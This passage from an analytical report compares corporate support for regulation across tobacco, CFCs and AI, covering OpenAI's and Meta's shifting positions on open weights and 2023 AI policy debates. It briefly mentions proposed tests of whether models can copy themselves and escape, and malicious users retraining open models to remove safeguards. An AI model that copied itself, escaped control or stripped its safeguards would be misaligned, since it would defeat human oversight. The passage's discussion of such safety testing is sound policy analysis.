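Philip Morris's rivals opposed the FDA bills. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard said the legislation would put them at a disadvantage. According to another article by Landman, the competitors argued that limits on marketing and new products would freeze market shares. Marlboro was already the best-known brand, while a smaller brand needs advertising to persuade smokers to switch. This fits Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs well, since the same rule would have hurt Philip Morris's rivals more than Philip Morris.

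The benefit to the leader is uncertain. Barker points out that less advertising would probably shrink the whole market. If a company sells half of all cigarettes and a limit on advertising cuts total sales by 4%, the company must raise its share to just over 52% to sell as many as before. Barker adds that the 1998 settlement had already closed most advertising outlets and that the constitutional protection of free speech would restrict further limits. He ultimately calls the split in the industry a mystery.

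An earlier case shows that a limit on advertising can help the whole industry. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Until then, broadcasters who ran them also had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which affected viewers more than the advertisements did, according to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009). When the advertisements stopped, the free messages stopped too, and the companies spent their marketing money elsewhere.

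The rivals' opposition even helped Philip Morris. A company lawyer told a member of Congress that it was "a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because then nobody would consider the effort pro-tobacco. Opposition from competitors is therefore weak evidence that a company is acting against its own interest.

### Why health groups supported the law anyway

Before 2009 no US agency regulated how companies made, marketed or sold cigarettes. Myers, in *FDA legislation*, argued that the industry had exploited this gap to hide the health effects of its products, manipulate nicotine levels and mislead people about supposedly safer cigarettes. Myers considered a law that closed the gap a major step forward even if Philip Morris supported it. The leaders of the main cancer, lung, heart and anti-smoking organizations (Smith, Connor and colleagues) sent a joint letter urging the House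 to pass the bill, citing practical gains such as the ban on words like "light" and "low-tar".

The law's supporters also thought they could not win without the company. Several earlier bills had failed, and Glantz and colleagues acknowledge that supporters saw compromise with the industry as the only way to get FDA authority.

Glantz and colleagues opposed the compromise. They argued that the groups had negotiated its terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and should have asked for more after the 2008 election. They also objected that tobacco companies and growers would have nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, even though a court had found the companies guilty of deceiving the public about science. They wrote that even a perfect law would benefit Philip Morris because it would tend to preserve the existing market. The law did exempt products already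 on sale in February 2007 from the approval it required for new ones.

Both Barker and Glantz's group predicted that Philip Morris would use the law's detailed conditions to fight the FDA in court. Barker gave the example of an order to cut nicotine by half. The company could argue that smokers would smoke more to compensate or buy illegal cigarettes, effects the law requires the FDA to consider.

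Barker also reports that in 2007 the FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, warned that the bill might make people think cigarettes were safe. Philip Morris's polling had predicted this effect six years earlier. Congress responded by forbidding companies to suggest in advertising that the FDA had endorsed their products. Altria's chief executive had reservations about some limits on what companies could say, and Glantz and colleagues suspect he had this one in mind.

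Some of these disputes have continued for 17 years. The graphic warnings are still in litigation. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reports that a federal appeals court upheld a delay because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, which were on opposite sides in 2009, are now challenging the FDA's approval rule for new products. They complain that slow reviews hold back their vapes and nicotine pouches while illegal Chinese products flood the market.

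The FDA has loosened its policy on these products. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) describes the change as a win for the large companies. Health groups, pediatricians and parents sued the agency over it in July (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians and Parents Sue FDA*, 2026). In September the FDA (2026) said it would consider changing the approval rule too. Altria supported FDA regulation, but evidently not every use of the FDA's powers.

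### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. This report's most detailed source on DuPont's strategy is *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which was written with help from company officials.

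In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont responded much as the tobacco companies had. Together with other producers, it paid $3–5 million for academic research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that the industry supported 200,000 jobs. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

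Consumers and regulators turned against CFCs in the 1970s. Johnson Wax stopped using them in its sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. Losing that business left American producers with too many factories, and for more than a decade the price of CFCs rose no faster than inflation. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry alliance to oppose them.

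The science then seemed less alarming. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 put the expected ozone loss at 2 to 4%, far below earlier estimates, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. In September 1986 the company endorsed international limits on production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production over roughly the next decade. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

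DuPont's managers attributed the decision to withdraw to science. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe do not think this settles the question, since the company had already made its strategic choice in 1986. They also report that DuPont's vice president for external affairs argued internally that rivals would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and wanted the company to get most of the public credit. Managers also knew that the announcement would push customers to plan for substitutes. Congress heard only about the science, though these considerations are compatible with a sincere reaction to the panel's report.

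Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont could expect better profit margins on CFC substitutes than on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard to make, so few companies could compete. Nobody would pay that price while CFCs remained available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the chemical made up only a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

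Expiring patents are a weak explanation for why DuPont gave up CFCs, although some observers have suggested it. General Motors' laboratories discovered the original compounds in the 1920s, so patents on them had run out decades before 1986. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence, though their word alone would not prove much.

DuPont's emphasis on risk changed along with its business. After years of stressing uncertainty, it began stressing the danger of delay, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the CFC phase-out. At the same time, it argued against early limits on HCFCs, substitutes that also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. But the evidence against CFCs had also become much stronger in those years, so an honest company with nothing to sell would have changed its message on them too.

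DuPont did not get everything it wanted either. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. Electronics manufacturers, once among the most profitable customers, switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them.

### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and the suspicion has lasted. If they were right, the treaty would have let DuPont impose costs on rivals who were not ready.

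Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading substitutes. The numbers were low and flat until 1987 and then climbed. Compared with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which used a weighted mix of other chemicals as the comparison, gave smaller rises of 135% and 180%, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

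If companies had been hiding inventions, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Dugoua instead found a gradual increase, which for patents became statistically significant only in 1989. Trade secrets were also hard to keep in this field, and a company that delayed risked losing the patent to a competitor.

This does not contradict Maxwell and Briscoe, who credit DuPont with only limited progress before 1986. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but not how toxic they were or how to make and use them on a large scale. The competition to develop them had barely started, but DuPont could still have expected to win it because it had better laboratories than most of its competitors. Patent counts for a whole industry cannot show what one company's managers expected. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of the science, because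 the proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole arrived only months after the signing.

### Which rule the companies were avoiding

Both companies came to support regulation when they thought some form of it was inevitable, and both preferred a milder form than the one they feared. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs while the EPA wanted 10, and it preferred the Montreal compromise to stricter American rules. Philip Morris wanted a special law for tobacco because the FDA's ordinary powers might have led to a ban. A company's support for regulation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it expected otherwise, and the specific clauses it asked for are more informative than its general endorsement.

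The two cases left the public with different questions. With CFCs, people disagreed about whether the danger existed, and scientists could settle that without trusting DuPont, whatever profits it expected. Aircraft measured the chlorine compounds over Antarctica in 1987, and only one member of the panel that reported in 1988 came from industry. By 2000 hardly anyone doubted that smoking kills, and the argument was about whether the law Philip Morris wanted would save lives. Its documents prove that its support was strategic, but whether the law has done more good than harm depends on what the FDA does with its powers. When AI companies ask for regulation, both the size of the danger and the effect of the remedy are usually unsettled.

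## OpenAI and Meta: openness as a danger, a principle and a weapon

OpenAI and Meta have both changed their positions on whether to publish their AI models' weights. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work. It later sold access to closed models, arguing that a model can't be withdrawn once its weights are published, and in 2025 it began publishing some language models again. Meta promoted open-weight models until 2025 and then became more cautious. OpenAI's private reasons are unusually easy to check because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, made thousands of pages of emails, texts and testimony public. For Meta, the most useful comparison is between what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the public and what he told investors.

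### An open lab with reservations

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. But its founding document committed it only to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", as quoted in TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*. On an early web page, probably from 2017 judging by its stated staff of 60, OpenAI made a stricter pledge not to keep information private "for private benefit", although it expected to withhold some technologies later for safety reasons.

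The founders had planned for such exceptions before the launch. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded an email from someone who thought that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that if AI's abilities leapt suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the lab got closer to its goal, and Musk answered "Yup".

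Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was then competing for researchers with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, which could pay far more. When OpenAI published the email in 2024 in response to Musk's lawsuit, its summary quoted the case for becoming less open but stopped just before the remark about recruitment. The Decoder reproduces the summary in *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk with a blast from the past* and doubts whether Musk's reply, "Yup", was a clear endorsement.

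Sutskever's 2016 email presents openness as a help with hiring and safety as the reason for secrecy. This is nearly the reverse of critics' usual account, in which openness was OpenAI's original principle and secrecy its later commercial strategy. OpenAI had no product to protect in 2016. But the founders did think carefully about how they presented risk. The Decoder also reproduces a 2015 email in which Altman proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a message about the limits the world needed for safety.

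### GPT-2 and the first warning

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish it. OpenAI worried in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate abuse and spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size, and said the decision was an experiment and might be wrong. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model, so the most it could gain by withholding it was time for discussion.

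OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, while outside partners studied what people could do with it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, a version half its size 6.72 and a version a quarter its size 6.07, so withholding the full model after releasing the half-size one protected readers very little. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that the company already knew in August of five other groups that had reproduced the model, and MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers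 thought these copies had made the withholding pointless.

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was probably sincere. It published the model nine months later because the harm had not appeared, which a company looking for an excuse to keep a valuable model would be unlikely to do. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so withholding it brought publicity but no revenue.

But the company's commercial position was changing at the same time. In a timeline of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, it created a for-profit arm that could pay investors a limited return. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later left to help found Anthropic. Some of the people who first made the misuse argument at OpenAI therefore took it to another company that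 sells closed models, which fits the explanation that they believed the argument before they had a commercial reason to make it.

### Selling access

In June 2020, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, which gave customers access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. Customers' software sent text to the model and received text back, while the weights stayed on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI (2020) said it did not publish the model because sales would pay for research, safety and policy work, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and it could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access.

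OpenAI openly gave its commercial reason first. Its argument about misuse was also sound, though limited. The company reviewed each customer's application before launch and could cut off anyone who used the model for spam or harassment. It had made the same argument about GPT-2, when it had nothing to sell, but acting on the argument now earned it money.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's weights, size, hardware, training data and methods. Its technical report cited both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason for the moment, and that he expected safety to matter more later. A year later, Musk alleged in a lawsuit that the secrecy was commercial and had nothing to do with safety. Sutskever's account supports most of that charge, but not the claim that safety played no part.

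OpenAI had already removed the reference to open source from its founding certificate in 2022. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, the explanation was that openness would have helped competitors progress faster, though this is a reporter's paraphrase of a closing argument and the wording may be imprecise. If it is accurate, the explanation is hard to reconcile with the early pledge about private benefit, unless OpenAI meant that faster competitors would make a dangerous race more likely.

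### The plan to discourage rivals

In 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, attracted a lot of attention by publishing the weights of an image generator. On 1 October Altman emailed OpenAI's board about the company's open-source strategy. He wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability or somebody else did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and added that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted the passage after the trial (Willison (2026)).

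Texts from the same year support the plain reading. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Sutskever's worry that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and not going far enough "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, then a senior executive, thought that reaching more developers would help OpenAI keep its lead and reduce competition. She also objected to rushing out a model in a couple of weeks just because Stability AI was about to release one, saying that this did not match her motivations at all.

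Heath's other documents show that OpenAI was negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft at the time. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft first wanted to see $100 million in revenue. In October, the month of the board email, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a soft promise not to back competitors. Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to propose a similar condition to a potential investor. OpenAI's leaders were therefore trying to limit rivals' funding in at least two ways at once.

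Altman's proposal resembles predatory pricing, which Salop and Scheffman contrasted with raising rivals' costs. But giving away an old model is far cheaper than selling at a loss, because copying weights costs almost nothing and users pay for their own computers. The public would also have gained a free model, even if the motive was hostile.

The published passage can also be read more generously. Someone who feared both misuse and a race might want one carefully chosen open model on the market instead of many careless ones, and fewer companies competing to build the next. The passage does not mention misuse, but the danger of releasing another GPT-3 had fallen since 2020. In July 2022 an international group of researchers had published BLOOM, an open model of about the same size. The generous reading explains the wish to discourage other releases better than it explains the wish to make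 fundraising harder.

The email shows how Altman argued to his board, but OpenAI published no open language model for almost three more years.

### What the lawsuit did and did not settle

Musk had his own reasons to want these documents made public. In 2023 he founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a campaign to slow it down for xAI's benefit in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). At the trial, an OpenAI lawyer asked Musk whether he had open-sourced the advanced versions of Grok, xAI's model. He answered "No, but it will", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Another OpenAI lawyer asked the jury why a man who believed that advanced AI had to come from an open non-profit had launched a closed for-profit company.

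Both sides also quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers cited notes of a September 2017 call as evidence that he wanted OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. The fuller notes, which OpenAI published, show him looking for a way to turn the non-profit into a kind of company that could make profits while staying philanthropic in purpose. He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The remark is a rare private record of a founder planning how to present a commercial change to the public, and Musk later sued over that change.

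On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open, so no court has weighed the documents as evidence on that question.

### What OpenAI told the government in 2024

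In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on whether the government should do anything about advanced models with widely available weights. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed start-ups that build on open models, argued against restrictions, in line with their business interests. OpenAI (2024) did not ask for limits on open models, even though it sells closed models that compete with them.

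OpenAI praised open weights for helping academic research and letting people run models on their own devices. It wrote that there was not yet enough evidence of catastrophic risk from more advanced systems, and that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed models. It proposed that developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model should test it for catastrophic risks before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It wanted smaller developers to be exempt because testing could take up a substantial share of their budgets, so the burden would have fallen on large developers rather than small rivals.

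An open developer would still have found the proposed duty harder to meet. OpenAI thought testers should consider how far a malicious user could retrain a published model, and pointed out that such a user can often remove its safeguards. A closed developer can count on monitoring and filters that an open developer loses on release, so two equally capable models could get different verdicts under the same test. This may be correct, since published weights do have fewer defences. OpenAI added that the difference had limited consequences so far, because even its most capable models were not especially risky.

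OpenAI also had a concrete case. Working with Microsoft, it had recently caught foreign governments' hackers using its models and cut off their access. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI seeing them. This is much better evidence than anything the company had in 2019, but it shows only that closed access makes misuse easier to stop, not how much the hackers gained from the models.

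OpenAI told the NTIA that companies publish weights for reasons such as brand, recruiting and attracting developers. Two of these reasons also appear in private OpenAI messages, Sutskever's 2016 email and Murati's texts. OpenAI left out the reason Altman had given his board 18 months earlier, that a release can keep competitors from raising money. The agency would have found that useful, because it bears on whether open releases always increase competition.

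In July 2024 the NTIA recommended against restricting open weights for the time being and advised the government to monitor the risks.

### Opening again

In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. He said that not everyone at the company agreed and that the issue was not its highest priority (Willison). Two months later he announced an open model. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported a $40 billion fundraising that valued the company at $300 billion. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told Fortune that value was moving from models to the products built on them. An open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or send their data to its servers.

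OpenAI released the models, its first open language models since GPT-2, in two sizes in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It had tested them much as its comment to the NTIA had recommended, by retraining the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the retrained model stayed below its "High" risk level. Two days later it released GPT-5, its best model, only through its own service. This resembles Altman's 2022 plan to give away an older level of ability and sell the newest.

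In July 2026, Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its head of strategic futures, made a more openly economic argument on X about a new Chinese open-weight model. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him calling open-weight models "effectively ungovernable", but also saying he might be fine with publishing models with this level of risk. He objected more strongly that they "deter further AI capex" (spending on things like data centers) and would end with the state providing AI as a public good. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Sacks reportedly had nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI.

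Dellinger's article is hostile, and an employee's post is not company policy, especially when the company now publishes open models itself. But Ball's concern about investment would apply even if every open model were harmless. It is a commercial objection that he attached to a concern about governance, and readers should judge the two separately.

### Meta's case for openness, and its limits

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it has less to lose than OpenAI by giving models away. It released its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Llama 2 followed in July and was free for most commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users when it came out needed Meta's permission. That condition affected only a handful of Meta's largest competitors.

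Zuckerberg set out his case in an open letter in July 2024, published with Llama 3.1, then Meta's largest model. He openly gave business reasons. Meta did not sell access to models, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed company. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as its phone apps had long depended on Apple's rules. If many developers improved Llama, Meta would get better tools for its own products.

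In the same letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness would make AI safer, because more people could inspect an open model for flaws and large institutions with more computing power could use open models to defend against smaller malicious groups. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. He also accused closed companies of lobbying against open source to protect their business. Zuckerberg in his letter, Altman in his email and Murati in her texts all treated free models as bad for companies that hope to sell similar ones.

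In spring 2024 Zuckerberg told an interviewer that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed in kind and release became irresponsible. On 30 July 2025 he wrote in a letter that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In the letter he gave only safety reasons, but when he spoke to investors the same day he cited both safety and competition. He told them that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, and that the company wrestled with whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He also said that Meta's thinking had not particularly changed and that he expected it to keep releasing leading open models.

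The following April Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. It offered the model through its own apps and a private preview for selected developers, and said it hoped to open later versions.

### Which changed first

At Meta, the commercial change came first, by only a few weeks. In June 2025 it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and began hiring researchers at enormous cost for the new laboratory. A company that spends that much to build a model is more tempted to sell it or keep it private. Meta's models had not become noticeably more dangerous that summer, since its latest release, Llama 4, had disappointed many developers.

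However, other companies' models had changed. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July applied stricter safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people without expertise make biological weapons. Both companies sell closed models, so both had an interest in that conclusion, but the safeguards also took effort and inconvenienced their customers. Zuckerberg could have read the announcements and sincerely decided that the condition he had set in 2024 was closer to being met.

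OpenAI publicly expressed concern about safety before it had anything to sell, and it made its misuse argument about GPT-2 a year before its first product. The amount of safety language it published grew much later. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts selected words by year in 424 articles from OpenAI's website, grouping "safe", "safety" and "safely" together. The table sets some of these counts beside commercial events.

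| Year | "Safe" and variants | "Risk" | Commercial events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | No product |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | For-profit arm created |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | First sales of access |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | Further Microsoft investment |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | ChatGPT released in November |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | Microsoft's $10 billion; GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | Business growing quickly |

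OpenAI talked less about safety in 2020, when it started selling access to its models, which is evidence against the idea that it used safety talk mainly to justify closed access. The large increase came after ChatGPT had made the company famous. Commercial interests could explain that timing, but by then legislators and journalists were also asking about AI's dangers, and the models could do more harm. The counts are raw totals, so part of the increase must come from OpenAI publishing more articles. The count for "policy" can also mislead, because it peaked in 2017, when OpenAI's researchers mostly used the word for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions.

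GPT-3 is a better test of the misuse argument than any word count. In 2020 OpenAI kept the model's weights private, partly because nobody could predict how people would use them. By August 2025 OpenAI and several competitors had published the weights of much stronger models, so a malicious user had little reason to want GPT-3, yet OpenAI had still not released it. Preventing misuse no longer explained that decision. The company may simply have seen little demand, or it may have wanted to avoid disclosures about its training data.

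## 2023: licensing, extinction and the EU AI Act

In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models and signed a statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, while European officials negotiated the AI Act. Some critics think the large companies wanted rules that only they could afford to follow. Others think the companies talked about future catastrophes to draw attention away from harms their products were already causing.

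### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The dangers they listed included propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation.

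Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed the letter within a week, including Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of the AI laboratory Conjecture. The number later passed 31,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though in 2026 they spoke more favourably of slowing down.

Musk founded X.AI on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date, according to a business filing described in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. The Musk Foundation was the main funder of the Future of Life Institute, according to the EU's transparency register. A pause would have helped him, because it applied only to companies able to go beyond GPT-4 and X.AI did not yet have a model. Its first model, Grok, came out in November and was weaker than GPT-4 on the company's own tests.

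Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, complains that none of the executives who signed kept to the moratorium. This is unfair to Musk if the letter is read literally, because nothing he released that year was more powerful than GPT-4. But for the same reason, signing did not require him to give anything up. Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, so his commercial interest cannot explain the belief, though it may explain why he supported a moratorium.

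### Altman's proposal to the Senate

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a scientist who had signed the pause letter. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed that models pass safety tests before release, including tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and that independent auditors check the results.

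Altman said the easiest way to decide who needed a licence would be to measure the computing power used in training, but he preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create new biological agents. He did not want to slow down start-ups, researchers or open-source projects working below the threshold, and told Senator Peter Welch that "the regulatory pressure should be on us" and on Google. He also said the licences were for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), not for what existing models could do.

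IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Montgomery told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, but later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine needing one. IBM was not among the companies training the most capable models, so it had little to gain from a requirement to license them. It offered tools for checking AI systems for bias, and rules on uses would increase demand for these tools.

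Altman rejected the six-month pause, arguing that safety standards mattered more than a fixed period and that nobody knew what would happen when the pause ended. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, so by his own account the company was already going to do much of what the letter asked.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

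The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave equal prominence to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It also mentioned philosophers, legal scholars, economists and physicists. Most of these academics had no AI product to protect, and Hinton had left Google that month, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. A commercial strategy by the laboratories would not explain why such people signed. However, we can infer little about the executives from the academics' sincerity, just as we can infer little about the bootleggers in Yandle's story from the Baptists' sincerity.

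*Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post announcing the statement, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but nobody from Meta had. Meta was publishing its models' weights and had reason to fear limits on doing so. But its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had dismissed the fear of extinction for years, so his existing views explain Meta's absence as well as commercial strategy does.

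According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was kept short to open up discussion and to let experts see how many others shared their concern. It proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about policy could easily sign together. Executives could also sign without committing their companies to anything, so a signature is weaker evidence of concern than a promise to delay a model would have been.

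### What OpenAI had asked for in Brussels

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Systems for purposes such as hiring or grading students count as "high risk", and their providers must meet strict requirements, such as those on documentation and human oversight. GPT-3 was hard to classify because the same model could write a poem or assess a job applicant.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper in which it wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could use it in high-risk ways.

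In the same paper, OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. It thought rules on labelling AI content would be enough. It also wanted to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. Finally, it wanted companies to be able to update their systems for safety reasons without a long official assessment.

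The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It put "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many purposes, in a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI told TIME it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The documents do not show how much OpenAI influenced this outcome, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. Those two companies wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied AI to a risky purpose, often a smaller company than the one that built the model. This would have moved costs from large companies to small ones even without a licensing requirement.

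OpenAI's requests in Brussels and Washington were compatible, since it opposed strict rules for GPT-3 and asked for strict rules for much more powerful models, a distinction Altman also made at the Senate hearing. But the rule it opposed was part of a bill moving towards adoption and would have covered products it was already selling, while the rule it supported was only a suggestion and would have applied later. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained to TIME that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

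OpenAI's private and public positions had also grown closer by then. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. He later said the company had no plans to leave.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and three governments

That autumn the Parliament, the Commission and the member states negotiated the final text. They considered tiered rules, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. In a joint paper that November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models and proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and testing. There would be no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied AI and not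 in the technology itself. IBM took the same position.

Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for this outcome. Mistral had started that spring and published its first open-weight model in September. Aleph Alpha sold language models to businesses and public authorities. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. He had also helped organise an open letter in June in which more than 150 executives of European companies warned that the Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

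European developers were smaller and younger than American ones, so, according to the competitiveness argument, the fixed costs of compliance would burden them more. If they failed, European businesses and governments would depend on American models, and Europe would have little influence over the technology it was trying to regulate. This argument uses the theory of raising rivals' costs as a reason not to regulate at all.

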